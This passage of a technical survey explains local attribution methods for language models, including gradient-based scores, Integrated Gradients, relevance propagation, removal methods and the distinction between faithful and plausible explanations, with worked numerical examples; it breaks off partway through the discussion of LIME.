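# Local explanation methods for natural language processing and how they compare

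## What it means to explain a single output of a language model

A local explanation is an account of why a language model gave a particular output for a particular input. It usually takes the form of a list of numbers, one for each word or other piece of the input, called an attribution or a saliency map. Other local explanations pick out a passage of the text or give reasons in ordinary sentences. Large models compute with billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from them, so researchers have developed separate methods for finding it.

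Such explanations can help people debug a model. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes an early case, in which Ribeiro and colleagues used a program that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. They showed crowd workers the word scores behind ten of its predictions and asked which high-scoring words should not have mattered. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the program. They did this three times, and the program performed better on new text after each round.

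The newsgroup posts are full of shortcuts, which are simple cues that predict the label in the training data but aren't a sound reason for it. For example, some punctuation marks are more common under one topic only because of how the people posting there happened to write. A program that counts those marks will do well on posts from the same source and badly elsewhere, and this problem may not show in its accuracy figures.

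Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, also give a legal motive, citing the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, as a source of a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, trace that right to one of the law's recitals. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding by themselves, so how much the right requires is debatable.

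### From text to probabilities

Before a language model can process a text, software splits it into tokens. These can be words, parts of words or single letters, as *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) explains. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a long vector of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, adding information from the surrounding tokens to each one.

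A classifier outputs one number per class, called a class score or logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so logits of 2 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. A generative model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these into the probability that each token comes next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each step is therefore a classification, and Walker and Ewetz (2025) note in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that any attribution method built for classifiers can explain a single generated token.

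### Local and global, post-hoc and built-in

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs. The standard example of a model that people can read globally is a small decision tree, which might first check whether a review contains "not", then whether it contains "good", and give a verdict at the end of each branch. Anyone can trace every route through the tree, including routes that no review has yet taken. A reader who has the whole tree also has the local explanations, since the reason for any one verdict is the branch that led to it. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) make this point in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. It is much harder to work in the other direction, from single cases to groups of cases and eventually to the whole model, but they suggest that this is also possible.

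Language models are too complex to understand as a whole, unlike small decision trees, so most work on explaining them starts locally. Atakishiyev and colleagues formally define the local aim as finding, for a model *f* and an input *x*, a simpler function *g* that stays close to *f* for inputs near *x*. The definition doesn't require *g* to resemble *f* anywhere else.

Methods also differ in whether the explanation is added to a finished model or built into it. A post-hoc method explains a finished model without changing it. LIME, the method behind the newsgroup scores, is post-hoc. It repeatedly alters the words of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, without looking inside the classifier. A built-in explanation is part of the model itself, either because the model is transparent, like the tree, or because it produces an explanation along with its answer. Jacovi and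 Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against trusting an explanation just because it is built in. Many researchers had assumed that attention weights, the numbers a model uses to mix information between tokens, were interpretable by design, until several studies cast doubt on this.

### A list of word scores

Take a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, and give it the sentence "The film is not good". Suppose that it returns a high probability for the negative class. A list of word scores for that probability could look like this, with values invented for illustration:

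| The | film | is | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

On this account, "not" raised the probability of a negative verdict, "good" lowered it somewhat, and the other words had no effect. The list is short and easy to read, but a single number per word cannot show how words interact. "Not" counts against the film only because "good" follows it; in "The film is not bad" it would count in its favor. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives this limitation as the reason for methods that score pairs or groups of tokens.

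### Three choices behind every score

A score of +0.7 can be interpreted only if we know which parts of the input get scores, which number the scores explain, and what the input is compared with.

The pieces of the input that receive scores are called features, and they can be tokens, words, phrases or whole sentences. If "not good" counts as one feature, it receives a single score, which doesn't show how the two words interact. Researchers sometimes leave features out on purpose. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. This makes sense for most texts, but it would have hidden the shortcut in the newsgroup posts.

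The target is the number being explained. For the running example, it could be the probability of the negative class or that of the positive class. Since the two add up to one, switching between them reverses the sign of a score based on changes in probability. The target could also be a logit; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists logits and probabilities as the common choices. The choice matters a good deal. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) scored the prompts of 120 factual questions with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along a path from the baseline to the real input. Nguyen varied only the target, using the logit of the generated token, its probability, or the logarithm of its probability. The resulting rankings of prompt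 tokens correlated at between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order.

The mathematics accounts for the gap. Write $z_c$ for the logit of token $c$ and $p_c$ for its probability. The gradients, which measure how fast each quantity changes as the input changes, are related by

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k, \qquad \nabla p_c = p_c \, \nabla \log p_c .$$

The logit of token $c$ reflects only the input's effect on $c$, whereas the log-probability also reflects its effect on every competing token $k$. Using the probability instead of the log-probability multiplies the gradient by $p_c$, which does not change the ranking of the words at a fixed input. But $p_c$ changes along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so it weights parts of the path differently and can change the ranking.

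The baseline is the reference input that stands for missing information. A black image works well enough in image recognition, but text has no obvious equivalent. Many researchers have used the padding token, a filler that brings short texts up to a common length. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that the padding token's embedding could lie close to that of a meaningful word. It proposes the mask token instead, because some models are trained to fill in masked words, so the token should favour no word over another. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) supports this choice with a comparison that assumes a good baseline should bring the model's output close to zero. For inputs of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding. The mask token is not always neutral, however, since for an input of one token the output was 1.36 with the mask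 token and 1.40 with padding.

Most chatbots come from models trained without a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models generating text from left to right have no trained state for "no information here", and that they never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as absence. One alternative is to compare the input with another real text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which documents a software library for attribution, uses an example prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, and a baseline that replaces him with Sarah, a doctor in Seattle. The scores then explain why the model continued as it did for Dave rather than for Sarah, which is a clear question but narrower than why it produced that continuation. Similarly, the score of "not" in the running example will depend on whether the alternative is a gap,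 a mask token or the word "very".

### When the output is a long text

With a classifier, the choice of target is at least a choice among a few numbers. A generative model produces its answer in many steps, and every token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

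The target might be one factor of this product or all of it, and the features might or might not include the words the model has already written. Nguyen uses a translation to show that two choices of features can give different results that are both correct but concern different questions. Asked to put "The dog is black" into French, a model writes "Le chien est noir". If all preceding tokens can receive scores, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely next. If only the prompt can receive scores, while the French words stay in the input unscored, the credit goes to "black".

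Confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. Suppose a model summarises a document and adds a fact that the document does not contain. A developer scores everything before the invented fact and finds most of the weight on the summary's own preceding words. The scores show only what made the next token predictable, so the developer would be wrong to conclude from them that the document played no part. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. On the 120 questions, the model's own generated words carried 29% of the total weight, the user's question 25% and the system prompt 10%, while most of the rest went to formatting tokens with no content. When Nguyen excluded the generated words from scoring, only a little over half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens stayed the same. The answers were at most 16 tokens long and Nguyen used a single attribution method, so the percentages may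 not apply to long documents.

For a longer answer, a common procedure scores the prompt separately for each generated token and adds up the results. Walker and Ewetz object that the sum misses influence that passes through intermediate text. Suppose a prompt word largely determines the first line of a calculation, and that line determines the final answer. The direct link from the prompt word to the answer may be weak, in which case the sum will understate the word's importance. Walker and Ewetz instead multiply scores along each chain of tokens and add up the chains. This requires setting negative scores to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. In the running example, this would delete the −0.2 for "good", so the explanation would no longer show that the word counted against the output.

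Another response is to use larger features. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) matches sentences in the output with sentences in the prompt, on the grounds that people can follow an explanation at that scale. However, a score for a whole sentence cannot show how much a single word in it, such as "not", affected the output.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

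An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers often confused the two or didn't say which they were testing.

The running example shows how an explanation can be convincing but false. Suppose that in the training data, people who wrote "film" happened to be harsher than people who wrote "movie", and that the classifier predicts a negative label whenever the text contains "film". An explanation that highlights "not good" would satisfy almost any reader, but it would be false. The accurate explanation, which a developer needs, would highlight "film", even though that would look like a malfunction. Written reasons are even more likely to mislead in this way, because models learn to produce text that sounds right. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe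 such reasons as generally a "post-hoc narrative" rather than a verifiable record of the computation.

The harm depends on who relies on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

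Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation's usefulness does not establish its faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They would therefore exclude human judgement from faithfulness tests altogether, including comparisons with words that people marked as important. If people knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. Sun accordingly treats utility, or help with the user's own task, as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

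### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

A test without human judges needs some other standard, and no one can look up a model's true reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use rest on three mostly unstated assumptions.

The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. An explanation that can itself make decisions, such as a list of rules, is also unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's. If an explanation can't make decisions by itself, researchers can ask people to predict the model's output from it. It is doubtful that the assumption always holds. One review classifier might store "not good" as a single negative phrase, while another detects "not"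 and reverses the value of the next word. The two could agree on every review, and a method would still be right to explain them differently.

The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method fails this test if it gives very different word scores for "The film is not good" and "The movie is not good" when the model gives both the same verdict. One such pair is enough to refute a method, but confirming a method would require checking an enormous number of pairs. The test is also awkward for text because even the smallest edit to a sentence changes a token, which can change the meaning, whereas one can brighten a photograph imperceptibly.

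Word scores depend on the *linearity assumption*, which states that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Deletion tests also rely on it, since they check that removing the highest-scored words changes the output and that removing the lowest-scored words does not. The phrase "not good" violates independence because removing "not" changes what "good" contributes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption because the field relies on it, but they say they do not necessarily endorse it.

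### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

In most studies in 2020, researchers looked for a case in which a method violated one of these assumptions and, on finding one, called the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because such a case must always exist. An explanation is an approximation and contains less information than the process it describes, so the two must differ for some inputs. Every method would therefore be called unfaithful, which would not help anyone choose between them.

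Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, and where. The answer could vary by model and task. For example, a method might be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering. It could also vary by input, so a user might be able to rely on a method's explanation of one decision even though the method fails on others. Their argument against a yes-or-no verdict is strong, but they left the formal definition of a scale, and of "sufficiently faithful", as a challenge to other researchers.

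Later work has taken up this idea but not completed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and insists that an explanation must be able to fail the check applied to it. For instance, a method whose explanations stay the same after someone scrambles the model's weights reveals nothing about the model. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises a more basic problem with the tests for written reasons, which only check whether the model's answers and explanations are consistent with one another. A model could pass all of these tests even if the computation that produced its answers had little to do with the reasons it gave.

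## Scores computed from gradients and relevance propagation

Training a neural network involves working backwards from its output to calculate how much a tiny change to each number inside it would change the result. Continuing this backward pass to the embeddings of the input words also measures how sensitive the output is to each word. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the mathematics behind such scores in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They describe these methods as the family that needs the least computation and the first applied to deep networks.

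### From a gradient to a word score

For a target $f$ and the embedding $x_i$ of word $i$, the plain gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ is a vector as long as the embedding, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each number is the rate at which $f$ rises as the matching entry of the embedding increases and everything else stays fixed.

Nobody can read that many numbers per word, so the vector has to become a single score. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, list four ways that researchers have done this. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm is the length of the vector, or the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The mean averages the entries and keeps their signs. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the word's embedding and adds up the results. Its usual name is gradient times input:

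$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i .$$

The four can disagree even in a tiny case. Suppose that embeddings have only two entries and that the target is the score of the negative class for "The film is not good". With invented gradients and embeddings, two of the words might come out like this:

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | L1 | L2 | Mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (0.6, −0.8) | (1, 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
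| good | (1.1, 0) | (−0.5, 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 | +0.55 | −0.55 |

The L1 norm ranks "not" first, while the L2 norm ranks "good" first. Neither can show that a word counted against the prediction, because norms are never negative. The mean can be negative, but positive and negative entries cancel, so "not" scores only −0.1 even though two of its entries are large.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves in an appendix that if a word's embedding moves a small distance in any direction, the target changes by at most that distance times the L2 norm. A high score therefore means that the output would respond strongly to some small change in the word's embedding. The dot product instead estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

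The same disagreement appears in real sentences. In one film review that Bastings and colleagues ran through BERT, a widely used language model, the word "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient times input. A developer who wanted to check whether the model relied on famous names could not tell from these two scores.

The name "gradient times input" covers two formulas, so two papers that report results for it may be reporting on different scores. Bastings and colleagues take the dot product of the gradient and the input, whereas Liu and colleagues multiply them entry by entry and take the L2 norm of the result. In the table above, the second formula gives 0.72 for "not" and 0.55 for "good", so the signs are lost and "not" now has the larger score.

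### When the gradient is zero

Gradient times input comes from linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to get that feature's exact contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains that the gradient is the counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network. However, the gradient describes the network only very close to the input.

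Their counterexample is a network with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger $x$. The output is therefore 1 at the input $x = 2$ and 0 at the baseline $x = 0$. Only $x$ differs between the two, so it must be responsible for the whole change. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0.

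This problem, called saturation, also arises in text classifiers. If a classifier computes a probability $p$ from a single logit with the sigmoid function, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the scores shrink as the classifier becomes more certain. The ranking of the words does not change, because the factor is the same for every word. Saturation deeper inside the network does more harm because it can shrink the gradients for some words and not others.

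Integrated Gradients deals with flat regions by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model receives the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ it receives the real input, and in between it receives a blend of the two. In the example, the blend is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

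The scores always add up in this way, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise. In practice, an average over $m$ points replaces the integral. The formula reduces to gradient times input when the baseline is zero and the input itself is the only point ($m = 1$). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off. Their translation system needed 100 to 1,000 points.

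They also used the method to examine a classifier that predicted what kind of answer a question called for. Most high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But the classifier also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, a shortcut a developer would want to know about.

### Baselines for text and the space between words

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a word of no importance would have an embedding of zero. They concede that a sequence of zero vectors is not a valid input. Bastings and colleagues list the average embedding and the unknown-word token as alternatives, besides the mask and padding tokens, neither of which is reliably neutral.

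A good baseline solves only part of the problem, because the path also passes through the points between the baseline and the input. For a photograph, the point halfway to black is a darker photograph, but the point halfway between the embeddings of the mask token and "good" almost certainly belongs to no word, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is only 50,000 separate points in a space of hundreds of dimensions. The whole sentence is blended at once, so the model receives a sequence of vectors unlike any in its training. Sarpong and Commey point out that training does not constrain gradients in such regions. Completeness does not correct for this, because the scores add up to the right total on any path, while their division among the words depends on the path.

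Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along the Integrated Gradients path in LLaMA-3.2, an open model from Meta. They chose a text in which, according to the plain gradient, the word "Columbia" led the model to predict "liberal". Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline instead gave most of the weight to the earliest tokens, because the gradients near the baseline were very large and concentrated on the start of the text. They blame the attention sink, a tendency of language models to direct attention to the first tokens whatever they are. Further along the path, the highest gradients often fell on words such as "and".

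This explains how the path can distort scores, but it is weak evidence against the method as a whole because it covers only one text and one baseline, with 20 points, the lowest number in the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. "Columbia" is also considered the right answer partly because it is plausible. In the same paper's deletion tests, Integrated Gradients beat every other method in one of the 12 settings, a translation task with Google's Gemma-3 4B.

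### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated Gradients has to run the model many times. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass, but it replaces the gradient with a different quantity, called relevance. As *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) recounts, the method began as a way to score the pixels of an image. It treats the output as a sum to divide up. All of the relevance starts at the output, and each neuron passes its share back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

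$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that $j$ has received.

Consider a network with two inputs, $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0,\, 2a + b)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, 3b - a)$. The output is $2h_1 - h_2$. The hidden neurons have values of 3 and 2, so the output is 6 − 2 = 4. LRP then works backwards:

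1. The output's relevance is 4. Since $h_1$ contributed 6 and $h_2$ contributed −2, they receive relevance of 6 and −2.
2. The value of $h_1$ consists of 2 from $a$ and 1 from $b$, so its relevance of 6 splits into 4 for $a$ and 2 for $b$.
3. The value of $h_2$ consists of −1 from $a$ and 3 from $b$, so its relevance of −2 splits into +1 for $a$ and −3 for $b$.
4. In total, $a$ receives 5 and $b$ receives −1.

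The relevance adds up to 4 at every layer, a property called conservation. Gradient times input gives the same scores here because a small increase in $a$ raises the output five times as fast, and a small increase in $b$ lowers it at the same rate. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Ancona and colleagues that the basic form of LRP reduces to gradient times input in any network that has only weighted sums, with no added constants, and the function $\max(0, z)$. LRP can therefore differ from gradient times input only where the network has other components or the user chooses other rules.

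The division can become unstable, which is one reason to choose other rules. If two neurons contribute 5 and −4.99, the total is 0.01, and they receive 500 and −499 times the relevance being divided. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this, but some relevance is then lost. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Users often apply different rules to different layers, which can improve the results but means the name "LRP" does not fully specify a method.

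### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also works in one backward pass, but it compares the input with a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does. It runs the network on both and records how much each neuron's value differs between the two runs. At each step, the backward pass uses a multiplier, the difference in a neuron's output divided by the difference in its input. These multipliers combine by the chain rule, as gradients do.

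For the saturated function, the network first computes $u = 1 - x$, then $r = \max(0, u)$, then $1 - r$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $u$ goes from 1 to −1 and $r$ goes from 1 to 0. The multipliers for the three steps are −1, −1 ÷ −2 = 0.5, and −1. Their product is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in $x$ gives a score of 1. DeepLIFT gets the same answer as Integrated Gradients without evaluating the network at any point in between.

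This way of handling activation functions is called the Rescale rule. A second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative effects that offset each other. However, because DeepLIFT skips the middle of the path, it can score two networks differently even when they give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair, which LRP also scores differently.

### What transformers change

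The examples so far contain only weighted sums and simple activation functions. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also contain attention and normalization. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, and normalization divides a vector by a measure of its own size. LRP's proportional rule doesn't cover either operation, and gradient times input gives incorrect totals.

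In the product 2 × 3 = 6, the gradient with respect to the first number is 3, so gradient times input gives it a score of 6. The second number also gets 6, so the scores total 12, twice the output. Halving both scores makes the total match the output. At a normalization layer, the scores for the input vector's entries instead add up to zero, because doubling every entry leaves the normalized vector, and therefore the output, unchanged. One remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass.

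Researchers adapted LRP to transformers in stages. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* used it in 2019 to score attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and stopped the backward pass before it reached the words. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the early implementations by Ali and colleagues applied LRP rules only inside attention, leaving out the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer. The usual rule for an activation function in those blocks passes its relevance back unchanged.

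AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the backward rules for activation functions, attention and normalization. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies the method to forecasting models, gives its efficient form:

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, and the tilde marks a gradient computed with the changed rules. AttnLRP is thus a corrected version of gradient times input that still needs only one backward pass.

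The rules still depend on the architecture, so a new type of layer can require new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by working with elementary operations instead of layers. Software for training networks already records every operation in a graph. The paper's method, DynamicLRP, follows that graph backwards from the output, and each operation passes on its relevance once it has received relevance from all the later operations that use its output.

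### Jacobian Scopes

Chatbots raise a further difficulty because they choose each token from a whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues accept the gradient itself but consider a single token's logit too narrow a target. When they had LLaMA-3.2 translate a line of Dante that literally means "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind", the model spread its probability over several tokens, each of which would have begun a different phrasing. Explaining just one of them would mean explaining an arbitrary choice. Similarly, when the model continued a series of numbers, it spread its probability over about 20 numbers, only one of which was the correct value, 84.

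Their method starts from $y$, the last internal vector before the model computes its logits. The Jacobian $J_t$ is a table of gradients that shows how every entry of $y$ responds to every entry of the embedding of token $t$. Computing the full table would take one backward pass for each entry of $y$. Liu and colleagues instead pick a direction $v$ that stands for some aspect of the output and score each token by

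$$\lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2 ,$$

which takes one backward pass for all the tokens together. They propose three directions.

*Semantic Scope* uses the direction that raises the logit of a chosen token. The result is exactly the L2 norm of the plain gradient, so this is an existing method with a new name.

*Fisher Scope* concerns the entire set of probabilities. An obvious target would be the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. But the divergence between the original output and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient there is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature. With $W$ for the matrix that turns $y$ into logits and $p$ for the probabilities, they compute

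$$F = W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\big) W$$

and take as $v$ the direction in which a small shift of $y$ changes the probabilities most. Since $W$ and $p$ are already known, this requires no further runs of the model. The single direction accounted for only about 37% of the total sensitivity in the smallest LLaMA model, but using up to 256 directions barely improved the results.

*Temperature Scope* concerns the model's confidence and uses the direction of $y$ itself. Doubling the length of $y$ doubles every logit, so logits of 2 and −1 become 4 and −2, and the higher probability rises from about 0.95 to 0.998. Liu and colleagues recommend this version for numerical data. When LLaMA continued a chaotic but patterned series, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one.

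In one translation example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds. A long answer requires one backward pass for each token the user wants explained.

In deletion tests with six models and two datasets, at least one Scope significantly beat the older gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. The comparison somewhat favored the Scopes, since it matched the best of three Scopes with the better of two older methods in each setting. Many of the margins were also small. Like the plain gradient, the Scopes cannot show whether a word counted for or against an output, and they describe only small changes around the actual input, so they would still give the saturated function a score of 0.

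### Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution

Saturation is the main concern of Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They argue that a zero gradient does not make a word unimportant, because a larger change to the word could still alter the output. HETA scores the influence of token $i$ on a generated token by combining three quantities:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i \, (\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

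- $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that leads to the generated token through all the layers, weighted by the size of the vectors that attention passes along.
- $S_i$ measures curvature, or how fast the gradient itself changes as the token's embedding changes. It comes from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives.
- $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities before and after masking the token.

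In the main experiments, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5. All three quantities are positive or zero, so HETA cannot show that "good" counted against a negative verdict. A token that receives little attention gets a low score regardless of the other two quantities, so the method depends on how well attention reflects influence.

Pramanik and colleagues' example is weak support for using curvature, because the curvature in it is also 0. They use the function $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the point (0, 0), where the output and the gradient are both 0, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would give an output of 0.1. The function is flat around (0, 0), so its second derivatives are 0 too. Integrated Gradients also gives 0 with a baseline of (−1, −1), but only because the output is 0 at both points, which leaves no difference to divide among the inputs. Their smooth version, $\log(1 + e^z)$, has a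 similar problem, since at $z = -5$ its slope is 0.0067 and its second derivative is 0.0066. Only masking changes the input enough to detect the effect. Their experiments do favor the curvature term, however. In one test that swapped internal values between texts, the success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.77 without it.

The Hessian is too large to compute in full. With 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding, it would have about 2.1 million rows and as many columns. HETA instead multiplies it by random vectors, which does not require storing the full matrix, and averages the results. As written, the formula for this estimate uses only the part of the Hessian that belongs to the token's own embedding. It therefore omits the interactions between words, such as "not" and "good", that Pramanik and colleagues give as a reason for using second derivatives.

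The reported gains are also hard to interpret. On a test set that mixes relevant and irrelevant passages, HETA scored 4.80 with the model GPT-J, and the next-best method scored 3.60. The measure subtracts the weight on the irrelevant passage from the weight on the relevant one, and the weights add up to 1, so no score should exceed 1. On an established deletion measure, HETA scored only slightly higher than the next-best method, 0.60 to 0.59.

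Pramanik and colleagues report that the full method took 455 seconds for 1,000 texts with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on one A100 graphics card. An approximation that simplifies the Hessian and processes the text in overlapping windows took 245 seconds. For LLaMA-3.1 70B, 500 longer texts took 1,180 seconds, even with curvature computed in only the last six layers. These times are probably far too low. The paper gives the same 455 seconds for texts of 512 and of 1,024 tokens, although longer texts need more work. Masking each token in turn would also require 512,000 runs of the model for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, which would take well over an hour even at the card's peak speed.

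## Scores computed by removing words

Gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in a word's embedding. Removing the word and running the model again measures its contribution more directly. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it works for any classifier and, with some adjustments, for chatbots available only through a company's interface. But removal methods often need hundreds or thousands of runs, while a gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass.

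The methods are easiest to compare on a single example. Take "The film is not good" again, with the probability of the positive class as the target. To keep the arithmetic short, only "not" and "good" count as features, and the other three words always stay. Suppose that a classifier gives these probabilities:

| Words present besides "The film is" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
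| "good" | 0.90 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.10 |

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one word at a time and records how far the target falls. For a text $x$, with $x_{-i}$ for the same text without word $i$, the score is

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}) .$$

Scoring every word in a text of $n$ words takes $n$ runs of the model, plus one for the full text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, considered this too slow for long texts and approximated the scores with gradient times input. In their experiments, the approximation picked the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

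In the example, "good" scores 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 and "not" scores 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The negative score for "good" is correct, though it looks odd, because the classifier rates "The film is not" as mildly negative and adding "good" makes the rating more negative.

The two scores add up to −1.10, although removing both words changes the probability by only 0.40. Leave-one-out therefore lacks completeness. It can also miss words that duplicate each other. In "a superb and wonderful film", either adjective may be enough for a positive prediction, so removing only one changes the probability little and both score close to zero.

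### LIME

LIME, the method behind the newsgroup scores, removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with the following procedure for text:

1. Draw a random number of words to keep, then choose at random which ones. Repeat this to get several thousand altered texts.
2. Run the classifier on each altered text.
3. Give each altered text a weight that falls with its distance from the original, so that texts with fewer words missing count for more.
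4. Fit a linear surrogate, a weighted sum of the words present, to the classifier's outputs.
5. Report the coefficients as the word scores.

The surrogate is $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimizes the weighted squared error

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2} .$$

For text, $D$ is the cosine distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues select a fixed number of words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then refit the surrogate using only those words.

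The example has just four possible texts, so it needs no sampling. Suppose that the full sentence has a weight of 1, each text with one of the two words has 0.5, and the text with neither has 0.1. The best fit is then

$$g = 0.97 - 0.16\, z_{\text{good}} - 0.66\, z_{\text{not}} .$$

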